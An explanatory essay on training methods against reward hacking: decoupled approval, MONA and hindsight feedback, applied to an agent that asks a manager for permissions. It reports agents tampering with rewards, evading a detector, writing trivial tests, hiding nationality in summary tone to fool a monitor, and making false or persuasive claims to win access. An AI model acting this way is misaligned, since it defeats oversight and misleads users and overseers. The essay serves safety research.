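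Decoupling may also be less necessary when the rater is a language model. Uesato and colleagues compare their method with one in which a person scores each proposed action before the agent carries it out, so the action can't influence its own score. They call this impractical because the person would have to keep up with every step, but a simulated rater can do that. The developer can also start a fresh copy of the rater for each score, which removes any influence from earlier conversations and leaves the agent able to manipulate the rater only through what it reads for that score.

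### The REALab experiment

The main experimental test, from 2020, used REALab, a simulated three-dimensional world in which the agent's feedback is a score represented by the distance between two blocks. The agent can change the score by moving the blocks. The test did not involve language models or permission requests.

In the main task, small apples were worth 1 each and a large apple behind a locked door was worth 10. Standing on a sensor opened the door, and collecting the large apple ended the episode, so the best plan was to gather the small apples first. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10. They measured the return from the true rewards, which tampering could not alter:

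| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
| Secure reward, for comparison | 6% | 14.8 |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a tampering detector as a penalty | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval policy gradient, not decoupled | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval policy gradient, decoupled | 6% | 13.7 |
| Approval Q-learning, not decoupled | 26% | 9.5 |
| Approval Q-learning, decoupled | 12% | 11.9 |

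Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly, while Q-learning estimates a value for each action and usually picks the one with the highest estimate. The agent with the secure reward gained nothing by tampering, so its 6% rate is a fair estimate of how often an agent disturbs the blocks without any incentive. Decoupled policy gradient had the same rate.

Most of the improvement came from switching to approval scores. The standard agent used Q-learning, so the fairest comparison is with the approval agents that also used it. In that comparison, approval scores lowered the figure from 78% to 26%, and decoupling lowered it further to 12%. All four approval agents learned only from the score for each step, so later reward didn't reinforce earlier actions. The agents without decoupling didn't detour to reach the blocks, but they did tamper when the blocks were close to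 their usual route.

Each figure covers 5,000 test episodes but averages only two training runs per method. The standard agents' results varied by about 20 percentage points between runs, so the difference between 78% and 84% means little. The other agents' results varied by less than 3 points.

### How the detector failed

The detector was a neural network trained on labelled examples of tampering. Its estimate of the probability of tampering served as a penalty, and the episode ended if that estimate passed 50%. When Uesato and colleagues tested the detector on a standard agent that had not trained against it, it detected every episode with tampering.

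An agent trained against the detector eventually found a less conspicuous way to change the score, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without triggering the detector's cut-off. But the agent with a secure reward had nothing to gain by evading the detector, and adding the same detector reduced its tampering from 6% to 2%.

A detector for manipulative permission requests would face the same difficulty. Uesato and colleagues recommend combining penalties with training that doesn't reward undetected tampering. They also suggest using a detector only to decide whether to release a system, although an agent could still learn to evade it if tampering still increased its reward.

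### Keeping the samples independent

Q-learning needed a further correction because the action and the query, though sampled independently at each step, are correlated over the whole run. Early in training, an agent may favour tampering for a while, which makes tampering more likely as both the action and the query. High scores then tend to coincide with queries about tampering. The correction makes updates smaller for queries that the agent is likely to make.

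In a test with two actions, the right action had a true score of 1 and the wrong action had a true score of 0, but the wrong action added 10 to the observed score. Decoupled Q-learning preferred the right action more than 80% of the time in 98 of 100 runs. Q-learning did so in 15 runs without the correction and in none without decoupling. In the apple task, omitting the correction raised tampering from 12% to 19%.

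The policy-gradient proof also requires the query to come from the current policy. Language model developers often reuse conversations for several updates to save compute. If the samples came from an older version of the policy and the developer didn't correct for it, the average in the proof would no longer be zero, and some of the manipulation would influence the updates.

### Tests with language models

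No published experiment appears to have applied the full algorithm to language models. The closest test is *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025), which separates a model's grade of its own work from its reward. Africa and Ting trained two models of about eight billion parameters on three tasks, including writing one-sentence summaries of news articles. After each answer, the model graded itself. In one condition that grade was the reward, and in another the model still graded itself but the reward came from an outside measure of quality.

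When its own grade was the reward on the summarization task, Llama-3.1-8B soon earned about 0.95 while its measured quality was about 0.05. When an outside measure determined the reward instead, quality was about 0.20. The self-grades exceeded measured quality by about 0.92 when they determined the reward and by 0.55 when they didn't. Separating the self-grade from the reward prevented the inflated reward, but the model remained overconfident. An agent might likewise keep pleading for permissions after pleading no longer earned reward.

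Africa and Ting warn that separation may not be enough for models that understand their situation. Such a model might inflate its grades because people read them when deciding whether to deploy it, even if the grades never affect its reward.

### The need for a rater with foresight

The scores in the apple task came from a network trained on the true rewards, so the rater could already judge well how useful each action would be. Uesato and colleagues assume that accurate scores are available and leave open how to get them from people. Their proof guarantees only that the agent learns what the unmanipulated rater prefers, and the rater's preferences may be mistaken.

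Decoupling makes the rater's job harder because the agent usually doesn't take the action being scored, so the rater has to predict the result instead of observing it. To score a request for the database, it would need information on what the database holds, whether the summary files are good enough and what harm a refusal would do.

It also has to do this often. The agents in the apple task trained for roughly 100 million steps, far more than people could score, though Uesato and colleagues cite other approval-based methods that learned simple games from less than 15 minutes of human feedback. A simulated rater is cheaper than human raters, but scoring ten actions in each of the 512,000 conversations that LOGIGEN used would still take more than five million judgements, compared with 512,000 checks of the final result.

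Errors in those judgements can also cause harm without any manipulation. In the address correction, suppose the rater gives 0.5 to asking for permission to edit and 0.6 to telling the customer that the change is impossible. Decoupled approval would then teach the agent to give up, and the agent would lose the 0.72 that asking was worth.

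## Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval

Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA) trains an agent only on the score for each step, as the approval methods in the apple task did. It drops the separately sampled query, so the rater scores the action the agent takes. The optimization is myopic because later events don't affect the update for a step, while the approval is non-myopic because the rater tries to foresee how useful the step will be later.

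### The two objectives

Call the current step 1. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action that maximizes

r₁ + E[γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + γ³ r₄ + …],

where r₁ is the reward for this step, r₂ and the rest are the rewards for later steps, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count less. MONA favours the action that maximizes

r₁ + A₁,

where A₁ is the rater's forecast of how much this step improves later prospects. Nothing that happens at step 2 or afterwards appears in the formula.

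In the sales example, a message to the manager pays nothing by itself, so r₁ is 0. Suppose a rater who knows what the database holds gives 0.5 for carrying on with the summary files and 0.2 for asking for the database, however the agent words the request. With γ = 1, the two objectives value the agent's options as follows:

| Action when the files run out | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
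|---|---|---|
| Carries on with the files | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| Asks plainly for the database | 0.45 | 0.2 |
| Asks persuasively for the database | 0.70 | 0.2 |

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for a correct report also reinforces the earlier request that opened the database. Under MONA, that reward trains only the last step, in which the agent hands in the report. The request receives a reward of 0.2 whatever the manager replies.

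The change to the training code is small. Farquhar and colleagues collect attempts as usual, cut each one into single-step episodes, add the approval scores and run a standard update. A developer using GRPO would also have to compare several drafts of the same message instead of several attempts at the whole task. Without a rater to reward the intermediate steps, training would probably collapse, as it did when Qian and colleagues credited each turn with only its immediate reward.

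A good rater can also preserve honest requests. For the address correction, it could score giving up at 0, a plain request at 0.72 and a request that explains the error at 0.90, so the agent would learn to explain the error.

Those three scores happen to equal the expected task reward, which is the right thing to forecast only when the task reward is sound. If the rater in the sales example forecast the checking program's verdict perfectly, it would give 0.40, 0.45 and 0.70, and MONA would train the same behavior as ordinary training. Farquhar and colleagues prove the general result: if the approval for an action equals the future reward that the best possible policy would earn afterward, MONA finds a policy that is optimal for the original reward. They offer this as proof that MONA agents can be highly capable. But if the original reward function rewards persuasion, the optimal policy will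 use it. The rater therefore has to forecast whether a careful manager would be glad of the step, rather than whether the report will pass.

### What the agent has an incentive to control

The main theorem is about what an agent has an incentive to control, meaning anything it could earn more reward by setting directly. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent choosing an action has an incentive to control every later situation and reward. A MONA agent has an incentive to control only the immediate situation and the reward for the current step, including the approval score.

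The proof traces cause and effect. A message to the manager affects the reply, which affects the agent's access, which affects the final grade. In ordinary training, the final grade counts towards the message's value, so the agent has an incentive to control everything along the chain. The same chain exists under MONA, but the final grade doesn't count towards the message's value.

The theorem describes only what training rewards, and Farquhar and colleagues say plainly that MONA does not guarantee how a trained model will behave. A model may carry over habits or goals from earlier training, or take the first step of a hack by accident because that step looks good to the rater. Farquhar and colleagues consider such accidents much less dangerous than deliberate search, since few long plans look good at every step and still end badly.

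That is less reassuring for permission requests, because an agent can talk a manager into opening a database with one message and then do ordinary work on a report. If the message looks reasonable to the rater, the rest of the plan doesn't depend on luck.

### Two experiments with a language model

Farquhar and colleagues first compared the methods on two-step tasks. The agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024. Both methods used identical feedback, so the only difference was whether reward from the second step also trained the first step.

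In the first task, test-driven development, the agent wrote ten tests and then the code. A frozen copy of Gemini scored the tests from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness, but did not check whether they covered the problem. The reward for the code was the fraction of the agent's own tests that it passed, minus a penalty for length. Easy tests therefore did not lower the agent's reward at the first step, and they made the second step easier.

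The model already solved such problems well, so to leave room for improvement, the researchers told it that it was a bad programmer. They trained it on 649 problems, tested it on 500, and ran each method ten times.

After 300 to 400 updates, both agents were writing better code. By about 500, the ordinary agent was cheating heavily. When asked to sort a list of numbers, it wrote the same test ten times with a list that was already in order, then wrote code that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list. The ordinary agent earned more of the reward that training measured, but the MONA agent did better on high-quality tests that neither agent had written. The MONA agent had also tried the hack during training, but the later reward never reinforced writing easy tests.

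The loan task is closer to persuasion, because the agent's first message influences a later decision. The agent rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan after reading only the rewritten version. A monitor, again a copy of Gemini, deducted up to 1 point if the rewrite mentioned or hinted at nationality. A correct decision earned 1 point and an incorrect one lost 1.

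The researchers invented the applications so that the correct answer was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. Whether income exceeded expenses predicted the answer only 70% of the time. An agent that ignored nationality could therefore average at most

0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.4.

Across five runs, the MONA agents reached roughly this limit and the ordinary agents exceeded it, although the monitor penalized almost nothing in either case. The researchers then switched the nationality in each application and nothing else. The ordinary agents' reward fell sharply, which shows that they were using nationality, while the MONA agents' reward hardly changed.

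The ordinary agents had learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. For a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113, the summary described the debt-to-income ratio as very low. When the researchers changed the applicant's nationality to English, the summary warned that the expenses left very little disposable income. In *Optimization around Control*, a talk about these results, Farquhar points out that even a person would find the slant hard to detect without seeing the two summaries side by side.

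In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so the agent earned reward for mentioning nationality. The ordinary agent hid it anyway, so the monitor may not be what taught it to hide. The researchers suspect that the model already tended to avoid the subject, so it seldom tried mentioning nationality openly and found the hidden approach first.

Similarly, a model that learned not to plead in earlier safety training may learn to persuade through its choice of facts when it requests permission, even if no detector ever penalized pleading. A developer who looked only for pushy language would miss this persuasion.

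Ordinary training does not always find a hack that would increase reward. In another task, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and Farquhar and colleagues expected them to learn to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this, and sometimes encoded their spending limits in their opening bids, but they always went back to competing, as the MONA agents did. The researchers attribute this to problems with the training set-up and call the results inconclusive.

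### Longer plans in a gridworld

Training language models on long tasks took too much compute, so the researchers studied longer plans in Camera Dropbox, a toy world on a four-by-four grid. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step, with a limit of 50 steps. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so the agent should earn the reward only once. The hack is to block the camera's view with one box, then push both boxes into the hole.

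For the approval scores, the researchers calculated how good each position would be for an agent that wanted exactly one box in the hole. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the final results from data that the original team released. They come from small neural networks trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm:

| Behaviour at the end of training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
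|---|---|---|
| Blocks the camera and scores twice | 91.5% | 0.0% |
| Pushes in one box, as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% |
| Fails the task | 0.7% | 0.1% |

Heath took these figures from the released files and did not repeat the full training, so they are a check on the original report rather than an independent replication.

Random errors in the rater's scores made an agent trained on a single step at a time fail more often, but a somewhat longer horizon could restore good performance without bringing back the hack. Persuasion is a harder test than random error because a persuasive message raises the score in exactly the cases where it should stay low.

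MONA can also remove a hack that an agent has already learned. When training started from a policy that always blocked the camera, the agent learned to behave as intended in about as many steps as a new agent needed. This would be useful for an agent that already argues for permissions it shouldn't have. Perfect warrant labels would not remove that habit, but a MONA rater that gives 0.2 for the request and 0.5 for carrying on trains it away. The agent would still plead in warranted requests, however, unless the rater marked pleading down.

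Nobody appears to have published a test of MONA on language-model agents doing longer tasks, or on permission requests. Heath's 2026 experiments used approval scores that a model had to learn, but only in the gridworld.

### When the rater reads the pitch

The rater in the sales example gave the request 0.2 when judging it by what it asks for. If the rater reads the agent's message and believes the false claim about the finance director, that score rises to 0.7, as could also happen with decoupled approval. Carrying on with the files still scores 0.5, so training now reinforces the persuasive request.

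The message earns that score whatever the manager decides, so persuasion is now a single-step hack, which MONA does not prevent. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem leaves the agent with an incentive to control the approval score, and they give the example of an agent that makes a human rater think an action will turn out well. They suggest combining MONA with methods that help raters judge single actions better.

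Training with a gullible rater could even be worse than ordinary reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent gets a noisy signal that persuasion works, because some persuasive attempts fail and some plain ones succeed. A rater that reliably gives 0.7 to persuasive wording and 0.2 to plain wording provides a much clearer signal, so the agent could learn to persuade in fewer attempts.

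On the other hand, the pitch has to achieve more. Under ordinary training, even a plain request for the database beats not asking, by 0.45 to 0.40, so any wording that helps at all adds to an existing advantage. Under MONA the pitch has to lift the score by more than 0.3 before asking beats carrying on. If it fools the rater with probability m, the average score for a persuasive request is

0.2 + 0.5m,

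which exceeds 0.5 only when m is above 0.6. A rater that falls for the pitch half the time gives it 0.45 on average, and training still favours carrying on.

That protection depends on how highly the rater scores the alternative. In a task where the summary files are nearly useless, the rater might give only 0.3 for carrying on, and a pitch that worked one time in four would score higher on average.

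MONA would not have stopped the flattery in therapy-talk, because that was also a single-step hack. The programming task has one too, since at the second step the agent can write code that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer. The penalty for long code discourages this, but MONA does not.

MONA does let the developer protect the rater, rather than the simulated manager, from persuasion. The manager can be as gullible as a real one because a grant no longer reinforces the request, unlike in ordinary training, where a grant leads to reward and the manager therefore has to resist persuasion. The rater still has to resist, but the developer can give it things that no realistic manager would have, such as the task's hidden facts and a neutral description of the request in place of the agent's own words.

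This works only if the rater and the manager are separate. If one model, with one view of the conversation, filled both roles, any message that persuaded it to grant access would also earn a high score. The rater also has to judge how the agent uses any access it is granted. If a careless manager grants access to the database anyway, and the rater gives a high score for using it because that will improve the report, the agent will learn to use whatever access it gets.

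A rater that ignores the agent's message can't reward a good explanation. Letting the agent explain itself to the rater would fix that, but Farquhar and colleagues note that it also makes single-step hacks more likely.

### How large a step should be

MONA's protection depends on how a developer divides the task into steps. Each message to the manager is normally one step, but the developer could instead treat the whole conversation, or even the whole task, as a single step. If the whole task were one step, the reward for the report would arrive within that step, and MONA would be no different from ordinary training.

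Suppose the agent makes the false claim about the finance director in one message and asks for the database in the next. If each message is a step, the claim is scored on its own, and a rater with access to the company's records can give it a low score. If the whole conversation is one step, a high score reinforces the lie along with everything else the agent said.

Very small steps also make rating harder, because the rater sees less of what the agent is trying to do and has to forecast further ahead. Farquhar and colleagues advise using the largest step that the rater can judge accurately, as long as it is safely smaller than the step an agent would need to do unacceptable harm. For permission requests, the message itself is a sensible step, because it contains the whole request and the rater can judge it before the agent has gained anything.

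The developer can also keep the steps as they are and let each update look further ahead. In this variant, M-step myopia, the agent maximizes

expected reward over the next M steps + approval score at the end of that window.

With a window of one step this is essentially MONA, and with a window that covers the whole task it is ordinary reinforcement learning.

A fixed window excludes later rewards that the usual discounting would only shrink. Suppose the agent asks for the database at step 1 and hands in the report at step 7. With γ = 0.9, the reward for the report counts toward the request at 0.9⁶ = 0.53 of its value, so the gain from persuasion falls from 0.25 to about 0.13. With a five-step window, the reward for the report doesn't count toward the request at all.

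Persuasion could still earn reward in two ways, though. If the agent made its request at step 3 or later, the hand-in would fall within the request's five-step window, and the request would get full credit for it. Training would not reward the agent for waiting, but it would reinforce persuasive requests that happened to come late. The approval score at the end of the window could also reinforce the request at step 1, because by step 6 the rater may be looking at a nearly finished report and may score it highly because the figures came from the database.

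In the gridworld, longer windows generally produced better performance and more hacking. The researchers also built a version in which the agent needed up to three boxes to block the camera, and found that the window could safely be longer when the hack was harder. Developers seldom know how long the shortest hack is, so the researchers recommend a cautious guess.

The relation isn't perfectly regular. Farquhar and colleagues give a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91, because a tempting second step leads to a disaster at the third. They also warn that when the window is longer than one step, rewards beyond it can still have an indirect influence by shaping the agent's later actions, which change what it earns within the window.

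### What MONA costs

A MONA agent usually earns less measured reward than an ordinary agent. In the sales example, it would average 0.40 and an ordinary agent 0.70. The 0.30 difference is exactly the reward the developer didn't want the agent to earn. But an agent that had failed to learn useful skills would also earn less, and the developer couldn't distinguish the two cases from the training curve alone. In the programming task, the researchers could distinguish them only because they had good separate tests.

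The agent also can't learn a strategy whose value the rater doesn't see. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind system that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players, who only later understood its strength. If a rater had scored each move in advance, AlphaGo would probably have learned not to play it.

For permissions, this drawback affects good requests that nobody expected. Suppose the company's tax filings would fill most of the gaps in the sales files, and any careful manager would let the agent read them. If the rater doesn't know what the filings contain, it gives the request a low score. The agent will then learn not to ask, even if every attempt that included the request ended in a correct report.

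The agent can still surpass the person or model that scores its actions. Farquhar and colleagues show that if the approval for each action equals the reward an expert would go on to earn after it, a MONA agent does at least as well as that expert. The agent picks the action that the expert predicts will lead to the most reward, which may be better than the one the expert would have taken. An agent that only imitated the expert would also copy the expert's mistakes.

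In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers not to use MONA on then-current systems. They thought reward hacking was still easy enough to detect and correct, and better monitoring should come first. They made an exception for cases where a developer cannot tolerate even a few disguised failures and does not trust the monitor to catch them all. They thought ordinary training against a weak monitor can make matters worse, much as a weak antibiotic selects for resistant bacteria. For example, an agent penalized for sending out malicious code might learn to compress the code so that a scanner doesn't recognize it.

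The case for waiting is now weaker. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* lists experiments from 2025 and 2026 in which language models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. In one, the UK AI Security Institute produced consistent cheating with open models of up to 120 billion parameters. These experiments don't by themselves make a case for MONA, though, because much of the cheating on coding tests takes a single step, such as writing code that recognizes the tests.

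### Ngo's objection

The researcher Richard Ngo argued against myopic training in 2020, partly because of the burden it puts on the rater, and Farquhar and colleagues cite his criticism. In ordinary training, a developer can wait to see how an email was received before rewarding or penalizing it, but a myopic rater has to decide when the agent sends it. Ngo argued that to train a capable agent this way, the rater would need to understand in advance everything the agent should learn to do, and might have to be considerably more intelligent than the agent.

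Ngo also argued that myopic training need not produce a short-sighted agent. If the rater scores actions by their long-term usefulness, an agent that thinks about the long term will be better at guessing the scores. In fact, for any approval function A, there is an ordinary reward

R = A(s, a) − γ × max A(s′, a′)

that makes the same behaviour optimal. Here s and a are the current situation and action, s′ is the next situation, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. Ordinary training adds the value of the next situation back in, which cancels the subtraction and leaves A. So whatever MONA can teach, ordinary training could also teach with a suitable reward.

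The equivalence is correct, but a developer would find it hard to use. The program that checks the sales report gives a reward of 1 or 0 at the end. To get the equivalent reward, the developer would need the same rater to give the same scores at every step, and would then subtract each score from the one before. The equivalence does show that a short horizon doesn't make training safe unless the scores are sound. The experiments show that the horizon still matters, because both methods used the same feedback and only ordinary training produced the hacks.

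Ngo's argument about manipulation is harder to answer. To judge an early step, the rater has to predict what the agent will do next. If the agent is working towards a clever pitch, a rater that predicts well enough will in effect read the pitch in advance and may fall for it. Ngo argued that a rater whose predictions are too vague to reveal the pitch will also be unable to recognize a good plan.

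Farquhar and colleagues argue that training gives a MONA agent no reason to adopt a plan the rater can't follow, because such a plan earns no extra approval. They accept that the agent could still learn to plan ahead, and that an agent with goals of its own might pursue them even if training doesn't reward doing so. They also argue that single steps are easier to judge than long plans, though they call this a pragmatic argument, not a proof.

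Judging a permission request takes less foresight than judging a move in Go or a decision about running a company. When the agent asks for home addresses to write a sales report, a careful person can tell whether the report needs them. But manipulation is just as much of a concern, because a permission request is an attempt to influence somebody's judgement, and the rater may be open to the same influence as the manager.

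Ngo preferred to add some myopic supervision to otherwise ordinary training. A developer could train the agent's messages to the manager only on the rater's score, and everything else on the outcome reward. The rater would then have far fewer steps to judge, and the agent could still discover better ways of writing the report. But the outcome reward would also train whatever the agent did before it sent a request. If the manager reads the project's status notes, the agent could learn to write in them that the summary files are unusable, then send a plain request.

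## How the approval score is built and when the incentive returns

MONA stops later reward from reinforcing a request, but that reward can still influence training through the approval score. If the rater scores a request by checking how it turns out, a pitch that wins a grant will score well because the report usually succeeds afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise against basing approval on an action's observed consequences, which rules out several existing ways of scoring steps automatically.

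### Six ways to score a request

Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to produce the score, in roughly decreasing order of safety.

The safest way to build the approval score is for the rater to imagine that it will finish the task itself and ask whether the agent's action would help. If the task is to write a sales report, a careful rater would use the summary files, so a request for the database scores low however the agent words it. But the rater only credits an action if it could complete the whole plan. If it wouldn't know how to get sales figures out of the company's tax filings, it gives no credit for asking to read them, even if the agent knows how.

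Judging a plan is easier than carrying one out, so the rater can instead predict how useful the action will be when this agent takes it, without seeing what the agent does next. The rater that gave 0.5 for carrying on and 0.2 for asking worked this way. Farquhar and colleagues used this method in their main experiments and expect it to be the right choice in many cases.

The rater can also delegate the forecast to a more powerful predictor, such as a prediction market or a stronger model. Although nobody observes an outcome here either, the full incentive to persuade returns if the predictor takes the manager's gullibility into account and accurately forecasts the checking program's verdict.

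Another option is to simulate the rest of the task, with the rater's policy taking over from the agent. The simulated manager answers the request, and the rater finishes the report. If the rater would not use the database even when the manager grants access, it succeeds 40% of the time whatever the manager says, and persuasion adds nothing. If the rater would use the database just because access was granted, persuasion adds the full 0.25.

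If the agent finishes the simulated task itself, the incentives are close to those of ordinary reinforcement learning. The one remaining benefit, according to Farquhar and colleagues, is that the agent can't gain from features of the real world that the simulator lacks. Training with a simulated approver removes that benefit, because the training environment is already a simulation and the rater can reproduce it exactly.

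The least safe method is to play out the task in the real environment and use the rewards that follow as the approval score. In symbols, this sets

A₁ = γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + γ³ r₄ + …

MONA maximizes r₁ + A₁, which is now the same sum that ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes. The training code still treats each step separately, but the agent learns to persuade as before.

| How the rater gets its score | Gain from persuasion in the sales example |
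|---|---|
| Imagines finishing the task itself | 0, unless the pitch changes its plan |
| Predicts how useful the request will be to the agent | 0, unless it believes the pitch |
| Asks a more powerful predictor | Up to 0.25, if the predictor forecasts the checking program's verdict |
| Simulates the outcome and finishes the task itself | 0 to 0.25, depending on whether it would use the database |
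| Simulates the outcome and lets the agent finish | 0.25 |
| Plays out the task in the real environment | 0.25 |

The methods near the bottom of the table are better at finding good requests that nobody expected. With these methods, an agent that asked for the tax filings and then wrote correct reports would get credit for asking, even if the rater didn't understand why the filings would help.

### Feedback that arrives with the reply

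Showing the rater even the immediate result of each action can bring back the incentive to persuade. A developer might do this to help the rater catch simple mistakes, such as clicking the wrong link, but the immediate result of a request is the manager's reply. Suppose the rater adds 0.4 to its score when it sees a yes, on the assumption that managers have good reasons for agreeing. A plain request then averages 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.24, and a persuasive one averages 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.44. Carrying on with the files still scores higher, at 0.5, but in a task where carrying on scored only 0.3, training would favour the persuasive request.

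Some recent training methods use this kind of feedback on purpose. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) presents SELF, a method in which a model reassesses each of its actions after seeing how the environment responded. Training then moves the probability of each piece of text in the action towards the probability the model gives it with hindsight. The deployed agent never sees future feedback, but its behaviour still reflects the feedback used in training.

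In a permission task, the environment's response would be the manager's reply. After seeing a yes, the model might assign a higher probability to the phrase that won approval, so training would make the phrase more common without any outcome reward. This is a conjecture about a case the method's developers did not describe. It would be easy to test by checking whether approvals raise the hindsight probability of persuasive wording.

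### The frozen model in the loan task

In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tested using simulated outcomes, rather than a monitor's rating, to set the approval score for the agent's summary. A frozen copy of the model read the summary and made the loan decision, and the reward for that decision became the approval score.

There was some reason to expect this to work. The frozen copy never learned, so the agent couldn't develop a private code with its later self. The signal also came from something other than the agent's future reward, as in decoupled approval.

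The agent quickly learned to influence the frozen copy. As in ordinary training, it hid nationality in the tone of the summary. Switching the nationality in the applications confirmed that the copy's decisions depended on it. The multi-step hack had returned, even though each update still covered only one step.

The researchers also gave summaries written by their trained agents to a frozen Gemini 1.5 Flash and compared its reward with what the agents earned when they made the decisions themselves. Early in ordinary training, the frozen model did nearly as well as the agent, so the slanted summaries worked through reactions to tone that the model already had. This helps explain why the frozen model was so easy to influence. By the end of training, the frozen model earned only about half as much as the agent, because the agent had become better at reading its own hints.

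A simulated approver also reacts to tone from the start of training. Suppose a developer scores each draft request by sending it to a frozen copy of the manager and having a frozen copy of the agent finish the report. Persuasion then gains the full 0.25 it gained under ordinary training. The agent might even learn faster, because the developer can average several simulated endings for each draft. Averaging sixteen endings would cut the random variation in the score to a quarter, making the advantage of persuasive wording easier to detect.

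The size of the gain depends on the simulated approver, not the one the agent actually talks to. The gain would be 0.025 if the simulation used the hardened approver and zero if it used one that never reads the message.

### Judging with hindsight

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, recommend giving raters the information that MONA withholds. In their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), raters judge an assistant's advice only after seeing a simulation of its consequences. Liang and colleagues argue that a rater who judges at the end of a conversation has to predict the outcome, and that the assistant can influence this prediction. Training then rewards the assistant for making the rater expect a better outcome.

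The researchers' main experiment used a shopping assistant. Each case had three products, each with a price and eight features. The assistant could see the full list of features, but the simulated customer had to ask about them. After the conversation, the customer chose a product or bought nothing. With immediate feedback, the customer judged the assistant right after this choice. With hindsight feedback, the customer judged it after a world model, which predicts what happens next, revealed whether the product met the customer's needs. Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, played both the customer and the world model. The researchers collected 10,000 training comparisons for each kind of advice.

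They measured true utility separately from satisfaction. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that failed the customer's requirement scored −1. A suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best possible result was 1. These are the results for a seven-billion-parameter assistant trained with PPO:

| Feedback in training | Satisfaction, from −1 to 1 | True utility |
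|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, outcomes simulated by Llama-3.1-70B | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, outcomes simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Training on immediate feedback produced an assistant that customers loved but that usually sold them the wrong product. In one conversation, it claimed that two of the three products had the 8K resolution the customer needed, although none did. The assistant trained with hindsight said that none of them had it.

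Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of an eight-billion-parameter assistant with 200 people, who read replies that the assistants had written in advance. Ratings given immediately after the conversation were almost the same, averaging 3.74 out of 5 for the assistant trained on immediate feedback and 3.69 for the one trained with hindsight. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. The average fell to 2.65 for the first assistant and was 3.71 for the second. The regret rate, based on whether buyers wanted to return the product, was 64% for immediate feedback and 23% for hindsight.

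The method works even with a rather inaccurate world model because the world model does not need the conversation as input. A false claim about resolution can't change what the customer finds when they open the box, so the assistant gains nothing by making it.

Hindsight could help with permission requests in the same way. A rater that accepted the agent's false claim about the finance director raised its score for the database request from 0.2 to 0.7. If the simulation later showed the director receiving the report and having no use for figures by household, the score could fall back to 0.2. The lie would then earn the agent no extra reward, even though the manager and the rater had both accepted it at the time.

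### Two kinds of hack

In RLHS, the assistant's words can still affect the outcome by changing what the customer decides to buy. This is harmless in the shop because utility measures whether the customer got what they needed. The manager's decision also depends on what the agent writes, but granting a request that a careful person would have refused can still lead to a correct report. A rater that sees only the finished report will therefore reward the agent for persuading the manager.

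The rater needs to see the harm as well. Suppose the simulation also shows that the agent opened thousands of payment records, and the rater deducts 0.6 for this. The outcome after a grant is then worth 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, compared with 0.4 without one. A persuasive request averages 0.34, a plain one 0.39 and not asking 0.40, so training favours not asking. If the simulation leaves out the payment records, or the rater deducts less than 0.5 for them, the persuasive request scores highest again.

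Farquhar and colleagues reply to Liang and colleagues that RLHS addresses sycophancy, a single-step hack, but that hindsight makes multi-step hacks possible. They cite the frozen model in the loan task as an example. For future systems with superhuman abilities, they think it is safer to keep the rater's judgement independent of outcomes and address single-step hacks in other ways, such as scalable oversight, a family of methods that help raters judge difficult work.

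| What the rater sees | A claim that later events would expose | A grant whose harm later events don't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The request only | Earns reward if the rater believes it | Earns nothing extra unless the request itself convinces the rater |
| The request and its simulated outcome | Usually loses reward | Earns reward whenever persuasion wins the grant |

The two experiments failed at different points, so their results don't contradict each other. In the shop, the measure of success was sound but the customer's predictions were the problem, so more information about the outcome helped. In the loan task, the measure of success was biased by nationality, so judging the summary by its outcome passed the bias on to the agent.

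The theory behind each method reflects the same difference. Liang and colleagues prove that if a rater sees N steps of the outcome, the measured difference in utility between two assistants is within

γᴺ⁺¹ × (largest reward − smallest reward) / (1 − γ)

of the true difference. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this bound is about 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50, so a rater should see as much of the future as possible. But the rewards in the formula are the user's real preferences. With a checking program that ignores payment details, looking further ahead gives a more accurate estimate of the wrong quantity.

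The sales example has both weaknesses. The checking program rewards reports that used the database, and the rater may believe a false claim. A developer could try to address both by applying Liang and colleagues' independence rule to the manager as well as the world. For every request, the simulation would produce one ending in which the manager agrees and one in which the manager refuses, using a neutral description of the permission instead of the agent's message. The rater would see both endings and judge whether a careful manager would be glad to have agreed.

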